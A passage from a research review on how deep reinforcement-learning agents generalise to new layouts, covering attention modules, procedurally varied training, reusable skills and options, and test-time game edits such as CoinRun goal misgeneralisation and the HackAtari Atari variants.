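The module treats each cell of the network's feature map as a possible object and adds its coordinates. For each cell i, it calculates three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then works out how much weight cell i should give to cell j:

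wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over all cells m)

Here d is the length of the key. The new description of cell i combines the values of all the cells using these weights. This method, called self-attention, applies the same learned functions to every pair of cells, however far apart they are, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer only compares nearby cells. But the coordinates are absolute, so self-attention does not guarantee object-relative behaviour.

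An agent with an attention module was tested in Box-World, a 12-by-12 room with coloured keys and locked boxes in random places. Each key opens a lock of the same colour, and most boxes contain another key. The agent has to open the boxes in the right order to reach a gem, and opening a wrong box can make the gem unreachable. The control agent had extra convolutional layers instead of the attention module.

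| Test | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels (1 to 4 boxes) | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New pairs of key and lock | 97% | 13% |

Both agents trained on random layouts, so varying the layout was not enough to make the control agent's behaviour transfer. The comparison is imperfect because the control agent had also learned its training task less well.

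The new pairs of key and lock were only partly new, since they had appeared in training, but only on paths that led away from the gem, where opening the box was a mistake. An agent could have learned to avoid those pairs, which would explain why the control agent did so badly. The agent with attention seems to have learned a more general rule about matching keys to locks.

Attention made much less difference in Collect Mineral Shards, a small collecting task built from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent with attention averaged 196 points and the control agent 187. Both beat a top human player's 177. Zambaldi and colleagues' results suggest that attention is most useful when an object's value depends on other objects, as it does with keys and locks.

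### Several kinds of layout

More recent work varies the kind of layout as well as the arrangement. *Kinetix* trains an agent on randomly generated two-dimensional physics tasks made of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. According to *DeepPHY* (2025), which uses these tasks to test models that process images and text, the aim is always to make a green block touch a blue one while avoiding a red one. The colours mean the same thing in every task, but the controls that bring the blocks together differ.

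*Kinetix* (2024) found that the trained agent could solve some handmade levels without further training. This is a harder test than CoinRun's, because handmade levels may lack the regularities of the program that generated the training levels. Starting from this agent also reduced the experience needed to learn difficult tasks. Some of what it had learned was therefore reusable, but this could be either general knowledge of how motors and joints behave or a rule about approaching the blue block.

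*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) directly compared different kinds of map. A simulated robot had to reach a goal using laser-scanner distance readings and the goal's direction and distance. Four programs each generated one kind of map: scattered obstacles, right-angled mazes, irregular passages, or layouts built from tiles in four styles. The researchers trained each policy for 100 million steps and tested it on 1,000 maps of each kind.

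| Trained on | Scattered | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Irregular passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tile layouts | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles solved nearly every held-out map of that kind. In mazes, it drove straight at the goal and usually hit a wall. Its observations were all relative to the robot, so it had learned an object-relative rule rather than memorised absolute positions. That rule worked well enough in open spaces but did not include going round walls. A policy can therefore score highly on held-out layouts with a narrow rule, even when claim (b) is largely built in.

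Jestel and colleagues call diversity of map generators the single most important factor for generalisation. Training on all four kinds of map raised mean success by 41 points compared with training on scattered obstacles alone, but by only 5 compared with training on the tile layouts, which were already quite varied. The policy trained on all four kinds had practised on every kind in the test, so its 91.5% success rate does not show how well it would do on a fifth.

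Supplying subgoals was the most effective change to the policy itself. A standard route-finding program called A* planned a path on the map, and the policy received the directions of the next five half-metre segments. This raised mean success from 90.2% to 98.9%, and success in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%. Giving the policy a memory instead of subgoals raised the mean to 93.5%, and giving it both was no better than subgoals alone.

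With subgoals, the planner decides where to go and the learned policy only has to follow the path safely. A simple handwritten controller that followed the same path at 1 metre per second succeeded on 96.8% of maps, so much of the improvement came from the planner. At 2 metres per second, the controller's success rate fell to 24.9%. The learned policies could travel at up to 3 metres per second because they slowed before tight turns. The reusable skill they learned was mainly control of speed and local movement.

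Varying the physics has a similar effect. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues varied the physical properties of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two standard algorithms performed fairly well with values similar to those in training and less well with more extreme ones. Varied training thus mainly helps learners handle the kinds of variation it includes.

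### How far short training explains the 2016 result

The deep Q-network probably failed on random boards mostly because its training was short. The CoinRun agents trained for 2,560 times as many moves, and the best FruitBot policy trained for 80,000 times as many. Badreddine and Spranger's deep Q-network, which did learn a game with random boards, trained for 100 times as many. The agents in Hill and colleagues' collecting game also learned without a list of objects.

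Other features of the 2016 network may also have hurt its learning. In Procgen, the small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train even with 200 million moves, though those games look much more complicated than crosses and circles on a plain background. Rainbow, a more advanced deep Q-network, also learned very little at first. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that very different levels were producing conflicting updates, and averaging the updates from eight copies of the program helped a great deal. A deep Q-network that learns from one random board at a time may face the same problem.

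As Garnelo and colleagues predicted, longer training on the fixed layout would probably not have helped. The Procgen agents that always played the same sequence of levels did badly on other sequences, and the Simple Zelda agents with the ordinary view still went left after at least 200 million frames of training.

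## Learners that store skills and reuse them

An end-to-end learner that copes with new layouts may be reusing a skill, but no separate part of the program holds that skill for a researcher to find. Other agents store skills explicitly, usually as options, each with its own policy and rules for starting and stopping. A researcher can then count how often the agent calls a skill and in how many places, which makes the first half of claim (c) much easier to check. The researcher still has to test whether the skill works in those places. Who chose the skills also matters, because a designer who supplies them has done part of the learning.

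### What a skill can sense

An option defined over absolute cells works in only one place. In *Building Portable Options* (2007), Konidaris and Barto therefore proposed that agents learn options in "agent-space", a set of features that the agent can sense in every task and that always mean the same thing, such as whether a doorway is directly ahead. A task's "problem-space" is the description of that particular task, including any coordinates. An agent can reuse an agent-space option in later tasks with the same agent-space, even when their problem-spaces differ.

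The offset tables of SRL+CS are an agent-space in this sense. However, portable skills solve only part of a task. Two doorways can look identical from where the agent stands when only one leads to the goal, so the agent needs other information to choose between them. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) later extended the idea to a portable "shaping function", which uses features shared between tasks to estimate how promising a new situation is. The agent learns this function from experience in a series of tasks, but someone must first decide which features the tasks share.

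Vereecken and colleagues instead describe the agent's situation by predictions about "outcomes", which are features of the environment that matter for reward and do not depend on the particular task. In the collecting game, one outcome might be touching a cross, and one prediction might be whether moving right twice will lead to it. On an open board, this prediction is true wherever a cross lies two cells to the agent's right, so the description is object-relative although it contains no coordinates.

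They prove that these descriptions allow optimal transfer between tasks in which a fixed sequence of moves can do as well as any policy that responds to the state. But a transferred policy is defined only for descriptions that occurred in the earlier task, and a new task may have many others. Splitting behaviour into skills reduces this problem, because the descriptions one skill needs may recur even if the whole task does not. In their experiments, these skills considerably sped up learning in entirely new tasks. The agents learned the skills from demonstrations, so the results are evidence that stored skills can transfer, but not that the agents would have learned them from reward alone. The manuscript is dated April 2026, but the research ended in June 2021.

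### Finding situations that need the same actions

Suitable features are hard to choose by hand for a robot with many joints. In *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL*, Daval, Peri and colleagues (2026) instead learned from recorded movements which situations are alike. Their method, CARL, cuts the recordings into segments of k steps. Each segment provides a starting state s, a goal g that the agent reached within those k steps, and the sequence of actions a it took.

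One network, φ, turns the state and goal into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for the actions. For each segment i in a batch, training reduces

−log [ exp(φ(sᵢ, gᵢ) · ψ(aᵢ) / τ) / (the sum of exp(φ(sᵢ, gᵢ) · ψ(aⱼ) / τ) over all segments j) ]

The dot product measures how similar two lists are, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small when the list for a state and goal matches the actions in its own segment better than those in other segments. If two journeys at opposite ends of a maze both require "forward, forward, left", their lists must match the same actions, so φ gives them similar lists even though their coordinates are far apart.

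Daval and colleagues added CARL to HIQL, a method that learns two policies from recordings. The high-level policy proposes a nearby subgoal, and the low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. In a toy test, they built five rooms that differed only in their coordinates and trained the policies in one of them. HIQL alone failed in the other four, while HIQL with CARL solved all of them.

However, the network φ had trained on all five rooms, so CARL had already learned which movements in the held-out rooms matched those in the training room. Only the policy had not trained in the held-out rooms. This is not zero-shot transfer by Kirk and colleagues' strict definition, because the method used data from the test rooms. In a larger test with 20 identical rooms, the agents trained on four. HIQL with CARL solved 12 of the other 16, and HIQL alone solved 8. The combined method's low-level policy,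 as described, receives the raw state as well as CARL's list, so it can still act differently in matching places. This may be why it failed in four rooms identical to those it had trained on.

CARL also improved scores on a benchmark of simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks. In the largest maze for a humanoid body, the success rate rose from 12% to 27%, and on a task where an arm arranges objects on a table, it rose from 38% to 71%. These scores support claim (a) but do not measure whether the agent moved a skill from one place to another.

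In a more informative experiment, Daval and colleagues removed some or all of the downward movements in the left half of a maze from the recordings and kept the right half unchanged. An agent that reuses one skill for moving down should be able to learn it in the right half and apply it in the left. The table shows success rates for two of the three bodies they tested, a point that moves freely and a four-legged "ant".

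| Downward movements removed on the left | Point, HIQL with CARL | Point, HIQL | Ant, HIQL with CARL | Ant, HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.0% | 66.0% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 81.0% | 63.7% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 75% | 59.7% | 36.3% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

With a quarter of the examples left, CARL helped the point agent considerably, while the ant agent hardly needed it. Performance collapsed under both methods when no examples remained, so no skill carried over to a region where the data contained no example of it. The low-level policy may not have been the cause, because removing the examples also left the high-level policy with no evidence that downward routes existed on the left.

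The loss that groups situations contains no reward. The grouping depends on the recordings, which must contain fairly competent behaviour, and on k, which the researchers set. The choice of k strongly affected success in the largest ant maze, which was 4% with k = 5, 73% with k = 25 and 26% with k = 75.

### Extracting skills from successful runs

Reward has a larger role in Fracture Cluster Options (FraCOs). In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Şimşek (2024) first train an agent on many tasks and keep the runs whose total reward exceeds a threshold. They cut these runs into "fractures", each made up of a starting state and the next few actions, then use a clustering program to group similar fractures.

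Some groups are useful only in a single task, so the method ranks all groups by the average of three numbers. The first is the estimated probability that the group will appear in a successful run. For a group that appeared in m of N tasks, this is (m + 1)/(N + 2), so a group that appeared in 45 of 50 tasks gets 46/52, or about 0.88. The second is the group's share of all fractures, and the third is an entropy term based on how often the group occurs in each run. In a maze of nine rooms, most of the highest-ranked groups took the agent through narrow gaps between rooms, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were important.

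The best groups become options, which the agent can then choose alongside its basic moves. Its successful runs then contain options as well as moves, so repeating the procedure produces options made of other options. In one experiment, agents acquired skills on 100 random maps of 14 by 14 cells, then learned new maps of that size and of 21 by 21 cells. They learned faster with each additional level of options. The skills stayed fixed in the new maps, but the agents continued learning there, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

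In these grid worlds, the designers gave the agent a view of the seven-by-seven block of cells around it and a number indicating the direction of the reward, so its view was already largely object-relative. They also set the threshold for a successful run, the length of the fractures and the number of options to keep. Reward determined which patterns of movement passed the threshold.

Cannon and Şimşek also tested FraCOs on eight Procgen games. The agents learned options on the first 100 levels for 20 million steps, then discarded the policy that chooses among options and trained for another 5 million. On average, they scored higher than PPO and two other methods, both on those levels and on later ones. But clustering did not work well on images, so the researchers grouped fractures only by their actions. A basic option was therefore a fixed sequence of three actions, and a neural network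 estimated where it might be useful. Such a sequence could help an agent jump over many different obstacles, but it cannot adjust while it runs, so it is closer to a reusable habit than to a rule for approaching an object.

### Reusing trained skills under a written plan

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, left the choice of skills entirely to people. Their agent moves through four rooms on a grid of 19 by 19 cells and has to reach a goal, which may be in another room. Doorways and goals change between layouts. The agent has only two skills, and reward teaches it how to perform each one:

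- GoTo reaches a target cell in the current room. It trained in one fixed room and receives the agent's position in the room, the direction and distance to the target, and whether the neighbouring cells are free.
- CrossDoor takes the agent through a doorway in a given direction. It trained on 20 layouts.

For each layout, the researchers wrote a plan, such as "go to the right-hand doorway, cross it, then go to the goal". The same GoTo policy can run up to three times in one efficient journey, each time in a different room. They compared this system with an ordinary deep Q-network that received the positions of the agent, the goal and all four doorways. They trained both with 20 random seeds and tested them on ten unseen layouts.

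The system with skills reached the goal 55.5% of the time after about 100,000 training steps. The ordinary network reached it 2.0% of the time after 500,000, and only when the goal was in the starting room. Removing the doorway coordinates from its input made no significant difference.

This is clear evidence that a policy trained by reward in one room can work in others, but much weaker evidence that storing skills caused the advantage, because the two systems also had different inputs, rewards and amounts of help. Nouri and colleagues did not train an ordinary network with the same subgoals and intermediate rewards, though they list this as future work. Such a network might have learned to follow the plan without separate skills.

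The 55.5% is also lower than the skills' training results would suggest. Training stopped when a skill had succeeded in 95% of its last 200 episodes. The longest efficient route crosses two doorways and uses five skills. If the skills fail independently, that route should succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and shorter routes should do better. Some skills therefore probably worked less well in the new layouts, although the results do not show which.

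A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that learned to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. The three skills succeeded 85.8% of the time when run in sequence. A single policy trained on the whole task averaged 91.4%, but it needed more training, and one of its 15 runs never succeeded. The researchers then froze the three skills and trained a fourth to place the cube on top of another. The frozen skills still lifted the cube 85.6% of the time, and the arm completed the stack in 71.6% of attempts. This shows reuse in a new task more than in a new layout, because the first cube appeared within the lifting skill's training range and the frozen skills could not sense the second cube.

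### When learned options collapse

People decided where these skills begin and end, and an agent that has to find those boundaries itself may not learn useful skills. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a method that uses the task's reward to learn both the policy of each skill, or "option", and the rule for when it stops. In a maze of four rooms, its agent recovered faster than ordinary learners when the goal suddenly moved.

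Options learned like this often degenerate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how each option may shrink to a single action, or one option may run for the whole task without stopping. In both cases the agent becomes an ordinary reinforcement learner. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes a third problem, in which several options become nearly identical.

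*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) explains why options shrink. A stopping rule that maximises reward lets an option continue only if continuing is worth more than choosing again. But choosing again is worth as much as the best available option, and the current option is one of those available. If the same values are used for both, continuing can never be worth more, so the option stops after every step.

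One remedy is to penalise the agent by a fixed amount, called the deliberation cost, each time it switches options, so that it switches only when the gain exceeds that amount. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* gives an extra reward for options that behave differently from one another and uses a new rule for when an option stops. Both remedies change the agent's objective, and someone has to choose the deliberation cost for each environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes finding a more general solution as an open problem.

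Cannon and Şimşek say that FraCOs prevent collapse by how they select options. Each option is a short sequence of at least two actions, so it cannot shrink to a single action or grow to cover a whole task. Fixed lengths also protect CARL, and Nouri and colleagues wrote their stopping conditions by hand. These methods avoid collapse largely because their designers decided when options end, whereas option-critic learns this from reward.

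Even when an agent does better with more options, the options may not be reusable skills. Liu and Jing trained option-critic in the four-room maze with one, two, four or eight options. They also trained versions that had to choose a new option after every step, which removes any extended behaviour. The table gives the average number of moves to the goal in one version of the maze, with a limit of 1,000. In the last column, the agent made 10% of its moves at random during training but not in testing.

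| Options | Learned stopping | Stops every step | Stops every step, more exploration in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Extra options helped just as much when none lasted longer than one step. Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a flaw in how option-critic learns. With its original settings, a single slightly favourable result in a state can make an option choose the same action there almost every time. In about 60% of states, a typical option was stuck on a move that no optimal policy would make. Adding options did not lower that figure, but it cut the proportion of states where every option was stuck on such a move from 59% to 4%. The extra options served as backups, making it more likely that at least one had a good move. With more exploration, one option was enough and adding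 others made the agent slower.

Spare copies might also help an agent recover when the goal moves, so the 2016 result is weak evidence of reusable skills. Liu and Jing's result does not rule out that reward can produce such skills, because their agents had one goal on one map and would have earned nothing extra for an option that worked elsewhere.

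## Changing the scene at test time

The section on average scores described tests that change one thing in the collecting game's scene and check whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Researchers have run similar tests in video games, training agents normally and then turning off learning before the tests.

The best changes leave the task no harder than before, because an agent that fails on a harder game may only lack skill. If it fails on an easier game, it must have depended on something that the change removed or altered.

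### Amidar with an edited board

In Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, the player moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it covers each line segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable copy of the game and trained a deep Q-network on the unedited version for about 50 million actions. The player and enemies always started in the same places, and the enemies' movements depended only on the time elapsed, so an agent could score well by memorising a route.

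After training, the researchers changed the board in one of five ways before each test game. They removed up to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already covered, or started the player somewhere else. The agent could not have reached these situations in training, however it played. For comparison, they tested it in situations it could have reached but normally didn't, such as those that arose after a person had played the first few hundred moves.

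Covered segments and new starting places caused the worst failures. The player mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the player had covered any segments. The agent also overestimated how much reward it would get from these states. In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut the agent's score to about a tenth, although the level was closer to completion.

Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of edited board to check that the edits did not make the game much harder. The agent trained on boards with some segments already covered earned 77% of what the original agent earned on the normal board, and the one trained with random starting places earned 90%. The agent trained on boards with missing enemies earned only 14%. This is surprising because fewer enemies should make the game easier, and they give no reason for it. The original agent's results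 on those boards are therefore hard to interpret.

An agent replaying a fixed list of moves would have kept moving from its new starting place, but this agent stood still. Its behaviour seems to have depended on how closely the screen resembled those it had seen in training. The boards with the worst results also produced activations in the network's last layer that were furthest from those for the training boards.

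### Breakout and learned rules about objects

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, ran similar tests on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Their system learns small rules of cause and effect called schemas. A schema might state, for example, that a brick disappears when a ball is next to it and moving towards it. Each schema is a template that applies at every position on the screen, and it makes its prediction only when all its conditions hold. Training adds schemas one at a time to reduce

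prediction error + C × (total number of conditions)

where the constant C determines how strongly the system favours simple rules. The system does not learn a policy. It uses the schemas to plan, working backward from a reward it could reach to the moves that would produce it.

The baselines were two versions of A3C, an end-to-end learner. One received only the image, and the other also received maps showing the type of object at each pixel and the parts of the paddle. The table shows average scores on altered versions of the game, without further training.

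| Change | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object maps | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |
| Good bricks on one side, bad bricks on the other | −3.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

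Raising the paddle comes close to testing claim (b), because the ball and paddle interact as before, only higher on the screen. Schema Networks scored about as well with the raised paddle as on the standard board, where they averaged 36.3. This result was largely built into the system, since every schema applies everywhere on the screen. The designers also supplied the objects and their attributes and told the system which attributes were positions.

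The object maps helped A3C when the paddle was higher and when there were three balls, but not when there was a wall or a moving target. Object positions alone were therefore not enough to handle every change. Schema Networks also had rules that apply everywhere and a planner that could aim at a new target.

A3C's failures are weaker evidence about end-to-end learners in general, because it trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what many Atari experiments use. Kansky and colleagues also don't report its score on the standard game, so it is unclear how much its score fell when the game changed.

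The test with good and bad bricks is the most like the collecting game. In training, bricks of six colours were worth 1 point and bricks of two colours were worth −1. The bad bricks appeared in random places and made up about a third of the total, so an agent that ignored colour would earn about a third of a point per brick on average. In the test, where half the bricks were good and half were bad, it would earn about zero, which is roughly what A3C scored. A3C did not learn to aim by colour even though the bad bricks were placed at random, perhaps because aiming at single bricks in a mixed wall is difficult and hitting everything earned a reasonable score.

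### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In Cobbe and colleagues' original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these, then put the coin in a random place the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

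Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The Amidar agent also lost its skills, which they would call a capability failure. They argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal that fits the rewards in training but not in the test. CoinRun meets both conditions. Further experiments suggested that the agents' goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall at the end of the level.

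An agent that ignores coins still touches many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game of the same name, with the coin at the right-hand end. With the coin moved, the agent collected it in 59.1% of levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down collected it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is little evidence that it could find coins. The trained agent was probably also better at staying alive, which could account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would, so it may have had a small influence on them.

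The reward was in a random place in another of their experiments. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which they had to pass the line to reach it. Their behaviour followed an object around the maze, but colour determined which object. If the aim was to collect lines, a test that only moved the yellow line would have missed the problem. (The next section covers a maze agent that trained with cheese in one corner.)

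Another test used a game with keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and agents earn a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward. Their key-collecting carried over well to the new mazes, but they had not learned when to stop, which is part of combining one sub-task with another.

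### Atari games with edited memory

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created HackAtari, the largest set of such tests, for the standard collection of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so they changed the games by overwriting values in memory while they ran. HackAtari contains more than 224 variants of over 33 games. Most variants are meant to be simpler than the original or equally difficult.

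In Pong, for example, an agent can use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, because the opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when it is below. Blüml and colleagues found where the ball's horizontal speed is stored in memory and used it to detect when the ball was travelling towards the agent. While it was, they kept resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the opponent stood still until the agent had hit the ball back. This change should make Pong slightly easier.

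A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and runs from −21 to 21. Five of the six agents that learned from pixels scored between 5 and 20 on the original game, but between −13 and −18 with the lazy opponent. The sixth, IMPALA, went from 9 to 6. Someone who plays by watching the ball would hardly be affected by an opponent that stands still. An unfamiliar picture, rather than the loss of a useful cue, may have thrown the agents off, but either way their play depended on the opponent's paddle.

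Blüml and colleagues also warn against using importance maps, a common way to check what an agent looks at, which mark the parts of an image that most affect its choice. For a typical Pong agent, the maps mark the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is tracking everything it should. But the maps don't show that it uses the opponent's paddle in place of the ball.

The main experiments covered 17 games. The text gives the number of variants as 30 in one place and 32 in another, but the full list in the appendix contains 32. The six pixel agents included a deep Q-network, three of its successors, PPO and IMPALA. All learned only on the original games, for 200 million frames each. Blüml and colleagues measured the effect of each change by

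change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

where a random score is what an agent gets by choosing moves at random. In Pong, PPO went from 18 to −15, and the random score was −20.6 in both versions. Its advantage over random play therefore fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%.

Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variants overall. IMPALA did best of the pixel agents, and its average on the variants was still above that of expert human players. But it lost more than half its advantage on 10 of the 15 variants that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people. One of the ten was Bowling, in which the random player scored higher than IMPALA both before and after the change, so that result is weak evidence of what IMPALA had learned. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA's training that might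 explain its lead, but no experiment separates their effects.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of ordinary images. Some received simplified pictures with the background removed, and others lists of objects with their types, sizes and positions. As expected, changing colours hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, which choose their actions with decision trees, did best, with an overall drop of about 20% and drops of under 30% on 9 of the 15 variants.

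Giving an agent a list of objects does not make its policy object-relative if the list records each object's position on the screen, as it did for one of these agents. The agent can also still learn shortcuts that rely on a listed object, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

### How people coped

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variant of each. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variant for 15. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had technical problems or had clearly stopped playing. The main text also gives the figure 134, without explaining the difference.

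People's scores rose a great deal on 11 of the 15 variants and moderately on another two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars now chased the player but each robbery earned more, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a different maze.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When all the cars stopped, people improved from 18 crossings per game to 36. The deep Q-network fell from 27 to 0 and PPO from 31 to about 8, even though walking straight ahead had become much safer. IMPALA rose from 33 to 35.

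The contrast in games like Freeway is convincing, but the study probably exaggerates how well people adapt. Everyone played the variant last, after the most practice, and some may have known what to expect, since a sample of the instructions says that all the cars are stopped. As few as eight people played each game. Some variants also award more points. In Asterix, people's average score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but the random player's rose from 219 to 2,063. Most of people's improvement came from the scoring, and the formula only partly corrects for this because it subtracts the random score without rescaling the rest.

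Percentage losses also don't show how good the agents were to begin with. When the maze in Ms. Pac-Man changed, people lost 37% of their advantage over random play, and the pixel agents lost between 67% and 98%. Yet people scored 674 points on the new maze, compared with 602 for the deep Q-network, 631 for IMPALA and 1,412 for the best agent. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, or over 900 hours of play at normal speed. They lost most of what they had learned and ended up roughly level with people who had practised for half an hour.

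People learn new games quickly partly because they bring so much knowledge to them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this knowledge by redrawing a game to hide different kinds of information, while keeping the layout and shortest solution the same. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door, using ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the aim.

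| What the redrawn game hid | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces could be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Which surfaces could be used, and which of them were alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| What each object was, and which blocks were objects at all | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
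| All of these | 20 minutes | 40 |

The general assumptions mattered more than specific knowledge. People took about twice as long when plain blocks replaced the key, door and other objects, but they could still see that a few blocks stood out and were worth visiting. When similar blocks covered every platform, they lost that clue too. Garnelo and colleagues' list of common-sense priors includes the assumption that things that look alike usually behave alike, and hiding this similarity was nearly as damaging. In the hardest version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

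Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learner on a simpler game. Changing the graphics roughly doubled the time people needed, from just under one minute to two. The learner needed about 4 million actions with either set of graphics. It trained from scratch each time, so it never relied on prior knowledge of what ladders and monsters look like.

The HackAtari comparison therefore compares people who have a lifetime's experience of objects with agents that have only seen one game. It shows that the agents did not acquire the flexibility that people have. But people already had that flexibility before their 15 minutes of Atari, so the comparison is not a fair test of how much each can learn from reward.

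### Which changes test for a reusable rule

A minority of the 32 HackAtari variants move objects or walls. Others change colours, remove enemies or alter the rules, and an agent can fail those for reasons unrelated to layout.

In Breakout, PPO scored 391 on the original game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. Since recolouring the bricks did not lower its score, it probably failed because it could no longer recognise the paddle or the ball. It might still have had a good rule for moving the paddle towards the ball.

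Removing enemies can remove the reward the agent was seeking. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey but also scores by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prefer fighting enemies to rescuing the joey. With the monkeys and coconuts gone, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. Even an agent with an excellent rule for approaching monkeys would score nothing without them. The test shows which goal the agent learned, as in CoinRun, but not whether its way of approaching that goal was reusable.

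The following changes are closer to moving a cross on a board. Each entry gives the score before and after the change.

| Change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | not tested |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
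| Boxing: player and opponent change places | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | not tested |
| Fishing Derby: fish change sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 | not tested |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |

The deep Q-network did badly on all of these. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, which a person might not notice, removed about nine tenths of its advantage over random play. Its behaviour must have depended on where things were on the screen, or on a sequence of events that the shift disturbed.

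PPO coped with the shields but not with the fish, and IMPALA coped with both. When the boxers changed places, IMPALA's score did not change, as one would expect if it responded to the opponent's relative position. But the confidence interval was also identical, and IMPALA ran on different software from the other agents, so it is worth checking that the swap took effect.

An agent needs more than object-relative behaviour in a new maze. Like Jestel and colleagues' robot, it may know how to approach a goal but not how to get round unfamiliar walls. People's scores also dropped, which suggests that this variant was not simply an easier version of the game, although the researchers think tiredness may have contributed.

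### What happens when training changes too

Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward is not enough without the right built-in biases and evaluations. Their experiments do show that these agents failed to learn robust rules from the original games. But each agent trained on only one version of its game. The opponent in Pong always followed the ball and the shields were always in the same place, so agents could rely on these facts without scoring any lower. These results don't show whether the same kinds of agent would learn a better rule from more varied training, but the Amidar and CoinRun experiments provide some evidence.

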